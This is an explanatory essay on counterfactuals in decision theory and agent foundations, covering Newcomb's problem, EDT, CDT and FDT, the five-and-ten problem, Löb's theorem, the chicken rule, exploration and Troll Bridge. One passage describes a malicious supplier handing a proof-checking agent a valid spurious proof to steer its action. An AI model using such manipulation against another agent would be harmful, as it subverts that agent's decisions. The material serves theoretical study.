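# Must the Open Problems About Counterfactuals Be Solved Before AGI Can Be Aligned?

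## The dispute and the terms it uses

A counterfactual is a statement about what would be true if something false were true, such as "If it had rained yesterday, the match would have ended early." Anyone who chooses between options relies on counterfactuals, because choosing means comparing what would happen under each option and then taking only one. People do this all day without a theory of how it works. Philosophers and computer scientists have good theories for many cases, but no agreed theory for a program that can read its own code, that other programs can copy or predict, and that might work out what it will do before it has finished deciding.

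Researchers disagree about how much that gap matters for the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do roughly the full range of intellectual work people do, though the term has no settled definition. Alignment is the task of getting such a system to pursue what the people responsible for it want. Agent foundations is the part of alignment research that uses mathematics and philosophy to study general questions about what it is to have a goal, to hold beliefs about a world larger than oneself, and to choose. Much of it comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Some people in the field think researchers must answer these questions before anyone can align an AGI, while others would rather work directly on the kinds of system companies are already building.

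An exchange from January 2022 shows the disagreement clearly. On January 1, Chris Leong offered a prize on LessWrong, a forum where much agent foundations work first appears, for the best post on his claim that nobody can explain counterfactuals without already using them. Leong's *$1000 USD prize* (2022) makes a fairly modest case for caring about this. He sees a lot of confusion about what counterfactuals are and how to construct them, and he expects that sorting out the foundations would clear up much of it. A commenter replied that Leong seemed to be pointing at a wider class of philosophical problems, about what it means for something to be true or correctly inferred. Once somebody spelled those problems out, the commenter expected to reject both the notion that "we need to solve all these open problems definitively" and the notion that the problems are gaps an agent foundations framework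 has to fill before it can support AGI safety.

### Acting and observing

Maria is leaving the house and wonders whether to carry an umbrella. She imagines the walk with it and the walk without it, with the same weather in both. One of those walks will never happen, and her picture of it is an action counterfactual, a counterfactual about what would follow if she took an action she may not take. A neighbour sees Maria set off with the umbrella and concludes that rain is likely, since she always reads the forecast. The neighbour's reasoning is good, but Maria would be foolish to leave the umbrella at home to keep the rain away. What we should expect when we learn that someone took an action can differ from what the action would cause.

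The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave this difference a precise form. He built on a tradition of causal modelling that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces to the biologist and statistician Sewall Wright in the 1920s. The same encyclopedia's *Probabilistic Causation* takes a standard example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. When air pressure falls far enough, the mercury in a barometer drops, and shortly afterwards a storm arrives. A diagram of this has one arrow from pressure to barometer and another from pressure to storm, but no arrow between the barometer and the storm.

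Each variable in such a model has an equation that gives its value from the values of its causes. An intervention, which Pearl writes do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the rest of the model unchanged (*External Validity*, 2015). On the diagram, this means erasing every arrow into X, as the machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains.

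Numbers make the effect visible. Suppose pressure is low on 20 per cent of days, and that the mercury drops and a storm comes on exactly those days. Someone who sees the mercury drop can rule out the other 80 per cent, so the chance of a storm goes from 0.2 to 1. Someone who forces the mercury down by hand has cut the arrow from pressure to barometer. Low-pressure days and ordinary days remain possible in their old proportions, the mercury is low on all of them, and the chance of a storm is still 0.2. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) states the general result for a common cause that has any probability p strictly between 0 and 1. With the variables of this example put in, it reads:

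$$\Pr(\text{storm} \mid do(\text{mercury low})) = p, \qquad \Pr(\text{storm} \mid \text{mercury low}) = 1$$

In the discussion under *$1000 USD prize*, Zack M. Davis argued that this machinery already answers Leong's question. A program can learn a diagram from its observations, include itself among the variables, and work out what depends on its decision by fixing that one variable and leaving the others as they were. Davis granted that he was skipping a lot of detail, including that the same statistics can fit more than one diagram. Leong answered that Pearl's diagrams do not solve Newcomb's problem.

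### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. The following version is from *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI. An agent stands before two boxes and can take both or only box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99 per cent of the time has already made her prediction and left. She put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box.

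Decision theorists mostly agree that one should pick the act with the highest expected utility. They disagree about which probabilities go into the sum. For an act a and possible outcomes o, with U for how good an outcome is, the sum is

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(a \hookrightarrow o)\, U(o)$$

where the hooked arrow stands for "if the agent did a, the result would be o". The rival theories are rival readings of that arrow.

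Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent values an act by what she should expect on learning that she had done it. The hooked arrow is replaced by ordinary conditional probability, which is the kind of reasoning the neighbour used. An agent who learns that she took only box B should be 99 per cent confident that the predictor foresaw this and filled it, so taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. (The paper mistakenly prints $999,000 here but gives the right figure two pages later.) An agent who learns that she took both boxes should be 99 per cent confident that box B is empty, so taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. An agent who follows EDT therefore takes only box B.

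Causal decision theory (CDT) values an act by what it would cause. In Pearl's terms, the hooked arrow becomes an intervention on the act. The predictor has already gone, and nothing the agent does now can change the contents of box B, so the intervention leaves the probability p that the box is full unchanged. Taking only box B is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so an agent that follows CDT takes both.

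If many agents of each sort face the predictor, those who take one box average $990,000 and those who take both average $11,000. Defenders of CDT know this and still favor taking both. On their view, the predictor has arranged to reward irrational people, and an agent already facing the boxes still does better by $1,000 if she takes both. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor ignores how an agent reasons and pays only for the choice, so anyone can collect by predictably taking one box. Nozick observed that nearly everyone finds the right answer obvious, but that people split almost evenly on what it is.

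One might conclude that EDT wins, at least for those who care about the money. The trouble is a second case, the smoking lesion. In an imaginary world smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion in an artery makes people love smoking, and the same lesion gives 99 per cent of those who have it a fatal cancer, against 1 per cent of everyone else. Smoking is worth the equivalent of $1,000 to the agent, and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. To keep the sums easy, suppose that everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. Then by EDT refraining is worth $990,000 and smoking is worth $11,000, the very figures from Newcomb's problem, and the agent refrains. But she has the lesion or she doesn't, and refraining does nothing about it. She is leaving the umbrella at home to stop the rain. The follower of CDT smokes, and here that looks plainly right. (There are refinements of EDT that also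 smoke in this case, though they then take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.)

Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory (FDT) in the same paper as an attempt to get the apparently better answer both times. Under FDT, an agent values an act by what would follow if her decision procedure gave that output everywhere it is run or predicted. FDT still uses Pearl's surgery, but the agent intervenes on the output of the procedure that produces her act, rather than on the physical act as in CDT.

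Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with calculators. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, though neither causes the other to do so. A good predictor who has modelled the agent's reasoning is related to the agent in roughly the same way. So when the agent supposes that her procedure outputs "one box", she must also suppose that the prediction was most likely "one box". The lesion contains no model of anyone's reasoning, so supposing a different output doesn't change whether she has it, and she smokes.

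| Rule | Value of one box | Value of two boxes | In Newcomb's problem | In the smoking case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | $990,000 | $11,000 | takes one box | refrains |
| CDT | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | takes both | smokes |
| FDT | $990,000 | $11,000 | takes one box | smokes |

The output of a given program on a given input is a logical fact, meaning that mathematics or logic alone fixes it, as with the sum on the calculators. If the agent's procedure in fact outputs "one box", then asking what would follow if it output "two boxes" means supposing something that contradicts mathematics. This kind of counterfactual is called a logical counterfactual. Yudkowsky and Soares say the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT is that there is no satisfactory account of logical counterfactuals. Their formula gives answers once somebody supplies a diagram of everything that depends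 on the procedure's output, but they do not know how to construct such a diagram in general. Leong was referring to this gap when he wrote that neither Pearl's methods nor FDT settles what counterfactuals are.

### Why a program might face such problems

CDT, EDT and FDT give the same advice when everything correlated with an act is correlated because the act causes it. Many ordinary choices are close to that, so the dispute may not matter outside Newcomb's problem. Leong had written that most people on LessWrong reject CDT because of Newcomb's problem. The commenter who answered Leong rejected the problem altogether as a test of decision theories, and thought that most people on LessWrong had done the same but seldom post about it. Neither had a count to support their claim.

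The case for taking the puzzle seriously is that programs can be predicted and copied. No known person predicts strangers' choices with 99 per cent accuracy, but anyone who has a program's code and knows its input can run it ahead of time and see what it will do. The same program may also be running in many places at once. A Newcomb-like problem is any decision in which something in the environment depends on a prediction or copy of the agent's choice, so it can involve copies without a predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two agents who know that they reason identically and who must each cooperate or defect in separate rooms. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Followers of CDT note that defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the other does, so they both defect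 and get $1,000 each.

Another MIRI paper, *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), gives the general setting by contrasting two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which for him is a function from button presses to pictures on a screen. He can ask what each sequence of presses would yield without having to think about himself, since he isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to affect. She is an embedded agent, one that is part of the world it reasons about and so can be modelled, copied or predicted within it.

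Emmy has no function to feed inputs into. Her action is itself a fact about her environment, and she only ever takes one, so it is hard to say what it means for her to choose the best of several. One of the open problems Demski and Garrabrant list is how she should reason about taking one action when she can prove that she will take another. Alexei never faces this problem. Strictly speaking, any AI system that runs on a computer in the world it acts on is in Emmy's position, but how often this would affect the system's behavior is a separate question.

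### Useful, required, required first

People who argue about counterfactuals and AI safety often fail to distinguish three claims. The weakest is that a good theory of counterfactuals would be useful, which a single example of it helping would establish. A much stronger claim is that the theory is required, meaning that without it nobody could make an adequate case that an AI system is aligned. Defending this claim means arguing that every adequate case depends on the theory, and one sound case made without it would refute the claim. The strongest claim is that the theory is required before anyone builds AGI. This adds the premise that developers could not build the system, keep it under control, and get the theory afterwards, perhaps with the system's help.

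Commenters under *$1000 USD prize* denied each of these. One, who had once given a talk on using causal diagrams to solve Newcomb-like problems, thought none of this work was interesting or relevant to AI safety, and so denied even that it is useful. Another objected to the order of work, saying that anyone who wanted an AGI to do well on Newcomb's problem should build the AGI first and then give it the essays on the subject to read, as one would with a friend. The commenter from the exchange denied that a framework for AGI safety has to have these problems solved "definitively".

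Much depends on what counts as a definitive answer. A definitive answer would be a theory of counterfactuals good enough that neither people nor machines would need to correct it later. Any system that compares its options has to use some treatment of counterfactuals, even if it is only a crude rule written by its designers. One can therefore think that a workable treatment is indispensable without thinking that a definitive one is. Leong argued that the question is important but did not say that alignment depends on the answer, so he and his critic, read strictly, could both be right.

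The dispute is over the two stronger claims, that the theory is required and that it is required first, and an objection to one may not apply to the other. An engineer who writes the counterfactuals into a design by hand, and can show that the design is safe, can object to the claim that the theory is required at all. A researcher who plans to leave the problem to later AI systems may accept that the theory is required but deny that it is required first. That researcher then has to show that those systems can be trusted with the work before the theory exists.

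## Why a program that can prove facts about itself can misjudge its options

Someone who cares only about money and can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill should take the ten. But a program built to choose by careful reasoning can study its own code, make no logical mistake, and still take the five. Demski and Garrabrant therefore use this choice as their central example of trouble with action counterfactuals, even though it involves no predictor, copy of the agent or hidden box.

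### The five-and-ten problem

The program's method looks sensible. It searches for proofs about what each action would bring and acts on what it finds. The agent, A, and its environment, U, are two short programs, and each can refer to the code of the other:

```
A():  search, up to a time limit, for a proof of a sentence of the form
         "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"
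         where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
      if a proof turns up in which x is greater than y, return 5
      otherwise return 10

U():  return whatever A() returns
```

If the time limit is long enough, the agent always takes the five. One would expect it to take the ten, because taking the five yields five and taking the ten yields ten. The search should therefore find nothing with x greater than y, and the agent should reach its last line and take the ten.

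The explanation depends on two facts about formal logic. The first is that an "if-then" statement, or conditional, is false only when its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false. Any conditional with a false "if" part is therefore true, such as "if 2 + 2 = 5, then the moon is made of cheese". Logicians call such a conditional vacuously true.

The second is Löb's theorem, which concerns formal systems, meaning fixed sets of axioms and rules of proof. The usual example is Peano arithmetic (PA), a set of axioms for the whole numbers that is rich enough to express statements about programs and about PA's own proofs. One might expect PA to prove, of any statement P, that if P has a proof then P is true. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove this only for statements that it can prove anyway. So anyone who shows, inside the system, that a proof of P would guarantee the truth of P has thereby shown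 that P has a proof. With □P for "P is provable", the theorem reads:

$$\Box(\Box P \rightarrow P) \rightarrow \Box P$$

This provides no way to prove most statements, because whether a proof exists doesn't affect the facts. But if an agent acts on what it can prove, a proof about its behavior can cause that behavior.

Let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0".

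1. Suppose that P has a proof, and that the search gets far enough to reach it.
2. The agent finds the proof. Five is greater than zero, so the agent returns 5.
3. The environment returns whatever the agent returns, so it returns 5, and the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not return 10, so the second half of P has a false first part and is vacuously true.
5. Both halves are true, so P is true. Hence if P has a proof, P is true.
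6. Nothing in steps 1 to 5 depends on anything except the code of the two programs, so the agent's own formal system can go through the same steps. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof.
7. The agent finds it and takes the five.

(The time limit adds a wrinkle, since the theorem as stated puts no bound on the length of proofs. A commenter under *A solution to spurious counterfactuals*, a forum post on one of the repairs below, points to a variant of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length.)

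The agent has proved that if it takes the ten, it gets nothing. This is true in the logician's sense because the agent doesn't take the ten. "If A() = 10 then U() = 10" is also true and provable. The logical "if" doesn't distinguish the conditional that describes the payoff from the one that is true only because the agent will do something else. Demski and Garrabrant call the bad derivation a spurious proof, and they call the wider problem, which they think can arise without proofs, the problem of spurious counterfactuals. Giving the agent more time to think makes the problem worse because a longer search is more likely to reach the spurious proof.

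The agent can be misled even by a proof it did not find itself. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which credits Benja Fallenstein with first raising the problem, describes an agent that receives a proof from outside and checks it. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which picks the policy that looks best from the agent's starting beliefs. Several early versions worked by searching for proofs.) If the proof is valid and concludes that some action is best, the agent takes that action. A malicious supplier can give the agent a spurious proof, and checking it offers no protection because the proof is valid.

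### Changing the order of the search

Demski and Garrabrant admit that the agent above has a built-in bias. It takes the five when it finds a proof and the ten when it doesn't. A fairer agent would look for any proof about what each action yields and then take the better action. Its choice would depend on which proofs it found first.

Suppose the agent tries short proofs first. It takes the ten, because the proofs that five yields five and ten yields ten are only a few lines long. But suppose somebody replaces the environment with a program that always gives the same payoffs as before but is much harder to analyze. Proving the payoffs directly now requires working through the complicated code. A spurious proof relies on the agent's own choice instead and hardly gets longer, so the shortest proof is now spurious.

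*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) identifies exactly which search orders are safe for a simple class of agents. For each action, the agent goes down a list of possible payoffs and records the first one that PA proves the action would yield. To avoid time limits, the paper gives the agent an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether a statement has a proof.

In the case of the two bills, suppose the list for the ten begins with 0 and the list for the five begins with 5. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take the ten, it would also prove every conditional about taking the ten, including the first one the agent checks. The agent would then record 0 for the ten and 5 for the five, and take the five. So a proof that the agent leaves the ten would guarantee that it does, and by Löb's theorem there is such a proof.

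Suppose instead that both lists begin with the highest possible payoff, 10. A proof that the agent doesn't take the ten would now lead it to record 10 for the ten. It would then take the ten, unless it had also proved that it doesn't take the five, in which case it might take the five. Either way, PA would have proved a falsehood. If PA proves only truths, no such proof exists, so the agent's record for each bill is correct and it takes the ten. Benson-Tilsen shows that, within this class, putting the best outcome first is the only order that guarantees the best action whatever the payoffs are.

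This repair works, but only when an agent reasons about itself. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein) studies a procedure that goes through outcomes from best to worst and picks the first action that provably leads to the outcome being considered. An agent that uses this procedure on itself gets the best outcome it can provably attain, but using it on another program can give absurd answers. Suppose "high", "medium" and "low" are worth 3, 2 and 1, and the agent evaluates a program that always outputs "low". PA proves that the program never outputs "medium", and so also proves that if it outputs "medium" the result is 3. If the procedure checks "medium" before "high", it names "medium" as the best choice. The repair protects the agent because a bad proof about the agent would change what the agent does, whereas a bad proof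 about another program doesn't change what that program does.

The procedure also needs certainty. There may be no proof to find if the environment contains chance, or if PA is too weak to settle what an action yields. Soares and Fallenstein note that this could easily happen when other agents are searching for proofs about what this agent will do.

### Playing chicken with the universe

Best-first search resembles an older patch that Benson-Tilsen traces to Vladimir Nesov, known as "playing chicken with the universe" or the chicken rule. Before the agent considers payoffs, it checks each action for a proof that it will not take that action. If it finds one, it takes the action immediately.

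The agent should never have to act on this rule, though it sounds reckless. If PA proved that the agent would not take the ten, the agent would take it, and PA would have proved something false. So if PA proves only truths, it cannot prove that the agent won't take the ten, or that it won't take the five. Step 4 of the argument above depended on a conditional whose first part was provably false. With the rule in the code, PA cannot prove the first part of either conditional false, so the spurious proof no longer works.

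*A solution to spurious counterfactuals* arrives at the same rule independently. Its agent searches for a proof of what an action yields and also for a proof that it won't take the action. If the shortest proof of what the action yields has n steps, then no proof that the agent won't take the action can have n steps or fewer. Otherwise the agent would find that proof and take the action, which would make PA inconsistent. For a wider margin, a designer can have the agent search up to n + 100 steps for a proof that it won't take the action. The commenter who mentioned the bounded form of Löb's theorem also dated the chicken rule to 2011 and added that later versions of proof-based decision theory work without stating it separately.

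Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unsatisfying even though it works. An agent that follows it sabotages its own self-knowledge, and nobody has shown that an agent able to edit its own code would choose to keep the rule. It is also unclear how to extend the rule to agents that reason with probabilities. The obvious counterpart is to take any action that has probability zero, but in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical statements, this may only raise the probability from zero to an infinitely small value.

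### Uncertainty and exploration

Even a machine that knows its code perfectly can't be certain what it will do, because cosmic rays strike chips and memory fails. The probability of each action is therefore never quite zero. Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons why this uncertainty often doesn't help. An agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces a five-and-ten problem can go through the usual spurious reasoning within that 95 per cent. And making every action possible in principle does not ensure that the agent will have sensible expectations about what would happen if it took that action.

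An example with a fork in the road brings out the second point. A deterministic agent has to turn left or right, and the grocery store it wants is on the right. It has studied its own program and become almost certain that the program outputs "left". When it asks what would happen if it turned right, it has two cases to consider. Perhaps it has misjudged its program, or perhaps the program outputs "left" and a fault in the hardware sends the machine right. Write d for the probability of a misjudgment and h for the probability of such a fault. If both are tiny, then to a close approximation

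$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{turns right}) = \frac{h}{h + d}$$

If the probability of a fault is one in a million and that of a misjudgment is one in a billion, the probability that the agent is broken, given that it turns right, is about 0.999. The agent therefore expects that if it turned right, it would be broken. A broken machine might do damage that outweighs the value of the groceries, so the agent turns left. But its hardware is working, and if it had turned right, it would have reached the store.

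Löb's theorem makes this worse. If the agent proved that its program outputs "left", it would take a right turn as a sign of a hardware fault, and so it would turn left. A proof that it turns left would therefore be enough to make it turn left, and the theorem implies that such a proof exists. The example requires the agent to be more certain of its program than of its hardware. That is a strong assumption for a complicated program, though not for a very short one.

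A more promising repair is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent takes each action with some small probability, whatever it currently thinks of that action. An agent that plays the five-and-ten game many times will eventually take the ten and see that it is worth ten. The agent must be unable to predict when it is about to explore, because otherwise it might treat exploration as a separate situation and learn nothing from it about its ordinary choices. One way to ensure this is a rule that the agent takes a different action whenever it is too sure which one it will take.

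Exploration solves the problem of the two bills if the agent faces them often enough. It fails when other agents respond to what kind of agent this one is. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code and wants someone who would never steal. A theft during exploration may be very profitable, because the interviewer could not have predicted it or may see no reason to punish a single anomaly. An agent that learned from this experience would conclude that stealing is profitable. But if it stole routinely, the interviewer would see that in the code and would not hire it. Exploration shows the agent only the results of an unexpected theft, when it needs to know the results of being the kind of agent that steals. The interviewer's prediction makes this a Newcomb-like problem.

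### The Troll Bridge

Chicken rules and exploration both work by making the agent choose actions for reasons other than how good they seem. Sam Eisenstat found a problem that exploits this, and *Troll Bridge*, a post on his results, presents it as a story. An agent wants to cross a bridge. Crossing safely is worth 10, and going through the stream instead is worth 0. A troll will blow up the bridge, giving the agent −10, if and only if the agent crosses for a dumb reason.

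In the first version, the agent takes the action with the best payoff it can prove, and stays off the bridge by default. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. Hardly anyone thinks PA is inconsistent, so the bridge is almost certainly safe. The agent reasons as follows.

1. Suppose I have a proof that crossing yields −10, and suppose I cross anyway.
2. My code lets me cross only if I have also proved that crossing yields 10, or at least 0.
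3. Then PA proves two different payoffs for something I actually do, so PA is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does yield −10.
5. So if "crossing yields −10" has a proof, it is true. By Löb's theorem it has a proof.

The agent goes through the stream. Its decision is defensible because it has no proof that the bridge is safe, since no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Its reasons are harder to defend, because it is certain that the bridge would explode if it crossed, when it should be unsure.

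In the second version, the certainty leaves the agent worse off. This agent weighs probabilities and has a chicken rule: if it gives crossing a probability of zero, it crosses. The troll blows up the bridge only when the agent crosses because of that rule. The same kind of proof stops this agent from crossing, although a sensible agent might judge that its logic is very probably sound, that the rule will very probably never apply, and that crossing is worth a small risk. If the agent were certain that crossing yields −10, it could cross only because of the chicken rule, and the troll would then blow up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, the agent therefore becomes certain that crossing yields −10. Even with a penalty of only 0.000001 for the explosion and a gain of 10 for getting across, it would still refuse, because it gives the good outcome no chance.

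A commenter under *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* describes the weakness behind this. The chicken rule guarantees that the agent can suppose it takes any action without contradicting anything it can prove. But for an action it normally rejects, such as crossing a bridge, the only cases that fit the supposition may be ones in which PA is inconsistent and the rule has been triggered. The agent would then be judging the crossing by what would happen if PA were inconsistent.

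*Troll Bridge* extends the argument to exploration, which it treats as closely related to the chicken rule. The chicken rule makes an agent take any action it has proved it won't take. Small changes lead from this rule to exploration: the agent could instead take any action with probability zero, or any action with probability below a small threshold, or each action at random with a small probability. If the troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses in order to explore, the agent again proves that crossing is bad. The post also considers an agent that uses logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. This agent could cross safely many times, collecting 10 each time, then one day find a proof that crossing is bad and never cross again. The post leaves out its proof of this last result, so the result deserves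 less confidence than the others.

People disagree about whether the agent's reasoning is so bad. A commenter made it sound reasonable by restating it: if I crossed, I must have proved that I am consistent, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do, so I had better not cross. A reply compared this with chess, where a player has to work out a move's consequences without assuming that only a madman would play it. Otherwise the player might avoid a good move only because it looks insane, when it looks insane only because the player avoids it. This principle seems right, though according to the reply, following it would not get the agent across the troll's bridge.

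Something like the chicken rule keeps spurious proofs from affecting an agent's ordinary decisions, but it also leaves the agent open to Troll Bridge, a problem that arises only with a peculiar adversary. *Troll Bridge* does not recommend dropping the rule, since the problems it prevents are much more common than the one it creates. The post mentions that a full theory of logical counterfactuals might offer a way out, but also that Troll Bridge may be too hard to solve, in which case agents would have to remain vulnerable to it.

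### Whether the problem is an artefact

Chris Leong, whose prize for work on counterfactuals began the exchange of January 2022, thinks researchers make too much of the problem of the two bills. In the comments on his announcement, he argued that spurious counterfactuals arise only because someone used a logical "if" in place of a counterfactual "if" so that they could reuse existing methods of proof. He found it impressive how far this substitution went, but not surprising that it failed somewhere. He thought almost any other design would avoid the problem, so avoiding it is only weak evidence for a theory of counterfactuals.

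Much of this is right. Every step of the Löbian argument about the bills depends on the logical "if". Designers can also avoid the problem by having the agent ask what the environment would pay some other program that returns 10, instead of what follows if this program returns 10. Benson-Tilsen points out that this gives the correct values whenever the payoff depends only on the action taken. The paper keeps to the harder question because it is about agents that could recognize copies of themselves by deduction, and an agent that imagines another program in its place no longer takes into account what its copies would do. Imagining this substitution is essentially the intervention of causal decision theory, and it leads to the same mutual defection when two identical agents play against each other.

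Jessica Taylor, who has written several accounts of how a deterministic program can be said to have choices, objected to Leong that the trouble isn't confined to proofs. Suppose an agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) is certain that it will take the five. The value of the ten then depends on a probability conditional on something the agent thinks has no chance of happening:

$$P(\text{gets \$10} \mid \text{takes the ten}) = \frac{P(\text{gets \$10 and takes the ten})}{P(\text{takes the ten})} = \frac{0}{0}$$

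The expression is undefined, so the agent has no value for the ten to compare with its 5, and nothing in EDT moves it to reconsider. Taylor accepted that CDT gets the ten, but pointed out that it does so by imagining something physically impossible, an act that does not follow from its causes. If a demon would destroy the universe at the first violation of physics, it would never act, and it should make no difference to anyone's decisions. But a follower of CDT who imagines its options as violations would have to imagine the demon acting.

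Leong replied that the problem was broader than he had realized, though he still thought it was hard only for particular systems with a weakness to it. He seems right on both points. EDT gives no answer, which a programmer would notice as a division by zero, while the proof-based agent gives a definite but wrong answer. But as *Troll Bridge* observes, both evaluate an action by adding it to what the agent already knows, as if the agent had observed it. This method breaks down when the agent already knows that it will do something else.

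EDT also has a repair of its own. *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* starts from the fact that an agent's certainty about taking the five is very fragile. If the agent gives the ten any probability at all, even one in a trillion, then the payoff conditional on taking the ten is exactly 10. So the modified agent doesn't condition on an impossible event. It uses the limit of its estimates across a series of nearby cases, in each of which every action has some chance of happening, and it takes the ten. (Game theorists use a similar device, the trembling-hand equilibrium, in which each player allows for a small chance that the others will slip.)

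The post's later edits report a flaw that appears when one decision is split between two agents that want the same thing. The first can stop, for a payoff of 0, or pass control to the second, which can choose between payoffs of 1/2 and 1. The pair can get stuck with the first always passing and the second always taking 1/2, because the second thinks that if it chose 1, the first would have stopped. The first never does stop, but in the nearby cases that define the estimates, stopping goes together with the second's choosing 1. The pair therefore gets 1/2 instead of 1 because of a threat that is never carried out and would make no sense to carry out.

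Several formal agents can reliably take the ten, but the problem is hard to attribute to one careless piece of notation. Researchers have met versions of it with proofs, probabilities and exploration, and their repairs have tended to fail on some further problem. In the discussion under *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, Taylor agreed that Troll Bridge is a difficulty for approaches that play chicken. She thought that such an approach is probably necessary for one of the post's two alternatives, the view that there are no real counterfactuals.

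The best argument that something deeper is wrong is that whoever writes down the five-and-ten problem has already divided the world into an agent and an environment. Someone outside the world can then easily find the right answer by putting different agents into the environment and comparing how they fare. Demski and Garrabrant observe that making this division is most of the problem, and that an agent inside the world cannot observe it. Soares and Fallenstein make a similar complaint about causal diagrams. An accurate description of a machine describes transistors, and no rule specifies which of them make up the single node called "the agent's action". Separating the agent from its environment is easy for one robot with two bills in front of it, but difficult for a program that has spread itself over many machines.

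### Agents that do not search for proofs

Demski and Garrabrant use the example of the two bills to argue that nobody can say exactly what it means to work out the consequences of an action, even when everything about the world is known and the only task is to pick the larger sum. Most AI systems do not choose by looking for theorems about their own source code, and Demski and Garrabrant do not claim that they will. They say they are not worried about intelligent machines getting into trouble by inferring their own actions.

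Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, can largely avoid the original problem. A typical learner has no beliefs about proofs. It keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action, and after trying the ten it has good evidence that taking the ten yields ten. The troll can still blow up the bridge every time the learner crosses to explore, in which case it may never learn to cross. But if its initial estimate of the reward for crossing is high enough, it crosses, collects the reward and keeps crossing. *Troll Bridge* therefore classes this as a non-example. A learner that avoids a bridge because the bridge has exploded on every attempt is responding sensibly to its evidence.

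A related obstacle, from Löb's theorem, also turned out to depend on the agent's reliance on proof. Researchers had asked for years when an agent could trust a successor that reasons as it does, and had found serious difficulties for agents that must prove their actions acceptable. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that this obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and sketches positive results for agents that maximize expected utility. The paper addresses a different question from the problem of the two bills, so its results don't carry over directly, but they are a reason to check, case by case, whether a failure found in agents that rely on proof also occurs in other kinds of agent.

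Reasoning with probabilities doesn't fully protect an agent. According to *Troll Bridge*, an agent can fall into the trap without knowing every logical truth, as long as it gives weight to the proofs it finds and eventually finds the wrong one. Some forum readers doubted this, arguing that Löb's theorem concerns systems with no limit on the length of proofs. The bounded variant partly answers them, but it doesn't by itself show that any particular limited reasoner would fall into the trap. The agents at risk would be those that reason about their own decision procedure and then act on the conclusion.

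Part of the problem can arise without any logical reasoning. If an agent wrongly expects an action to go badly, it avoids the action and so may never get the evidence that would correct the mistake. A simple learner that starts out believing that the ten is worth nothing, and never explores, will take the five for as long as it runs. Engineers know this failure well, and occasional exploration fixes it in the simple case. Exploration is less attractive when a single trial could be disastrous, and in cases like the security guard's it leads the agent to the wrong conclusion.

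People choose correctly between the two bills without any of these devices. If pressed to explain what taking the five would mean, someone who is sure to take the ten may say something absurd, such as "I'd have to be blind". This does no harm, because the absurd belief is about the worse option. The formal agent's absurd belief is about the ten, so it takes the five. Demski and Garrabrant infer that human decision-making does something that nobody yet understands. But people may be safe mainly because they cannot read their own source code. In that case, their success is weaker evidence of a hidden method, and a program that can read its own code would not automatically share that success.

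## Supposing that a mathematical fact were different

Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent has to suppose, for each option she won't take, that her decision procedure gave a mathematically impossible output. The output is impossible even if she doesn't know her own code, though her ignorance may keep her from noticing.

A program returns 1 to mean "take one box" or 2 to mean "take both", and in fact it returns 1. If we suppose that it returned 2, then 1 = 2, because it also returns 1. Subtracting 1 from each side gives 0 = 1, and multiplying each side by 1,000,000 gives 0 = 1,000,000, so an empty box holds a million dollars. Every payoff then equals every other payoff, so the agent can't rank her options. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement, a rule called the principle of explosion. The spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem rely on this rule.

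So FDT needs a way to suppose a mathematical falsehood without letting everything else follow. Yudkowsky and Soares first write the theory with an operator called "true", which takes a mathematical sentence and returns the probabilities that would hold if the sentence were true. With P for the agent's beliefs, x for what she has observed and V for how good the outcome is, the agent picks the action a that gives

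$$\underset{a}{\arg\max}\; \mathbb{E}\big(V \mid \mathtt{true}(\text{FDT}(P, x) = a)\big)$$

Yudkowsky and Soares then admit that it isn't clear how to define the operator, and they replace it with a diagram that somebody has to supply. Causal decision theory (CDT) needs a diagram too, but Pearl has explained how to infer causal diagrams from observation and experiment. Nobody has done this for the diagram that FDT needs, and Yudkowsky and Soares call it perhaps the largest open problem in the study of the theory. Experiments help less here than they do with barometers, because an experimenter can force the mercury down by hand but can't make a program return a different output on the same input without replacing it with a different program.

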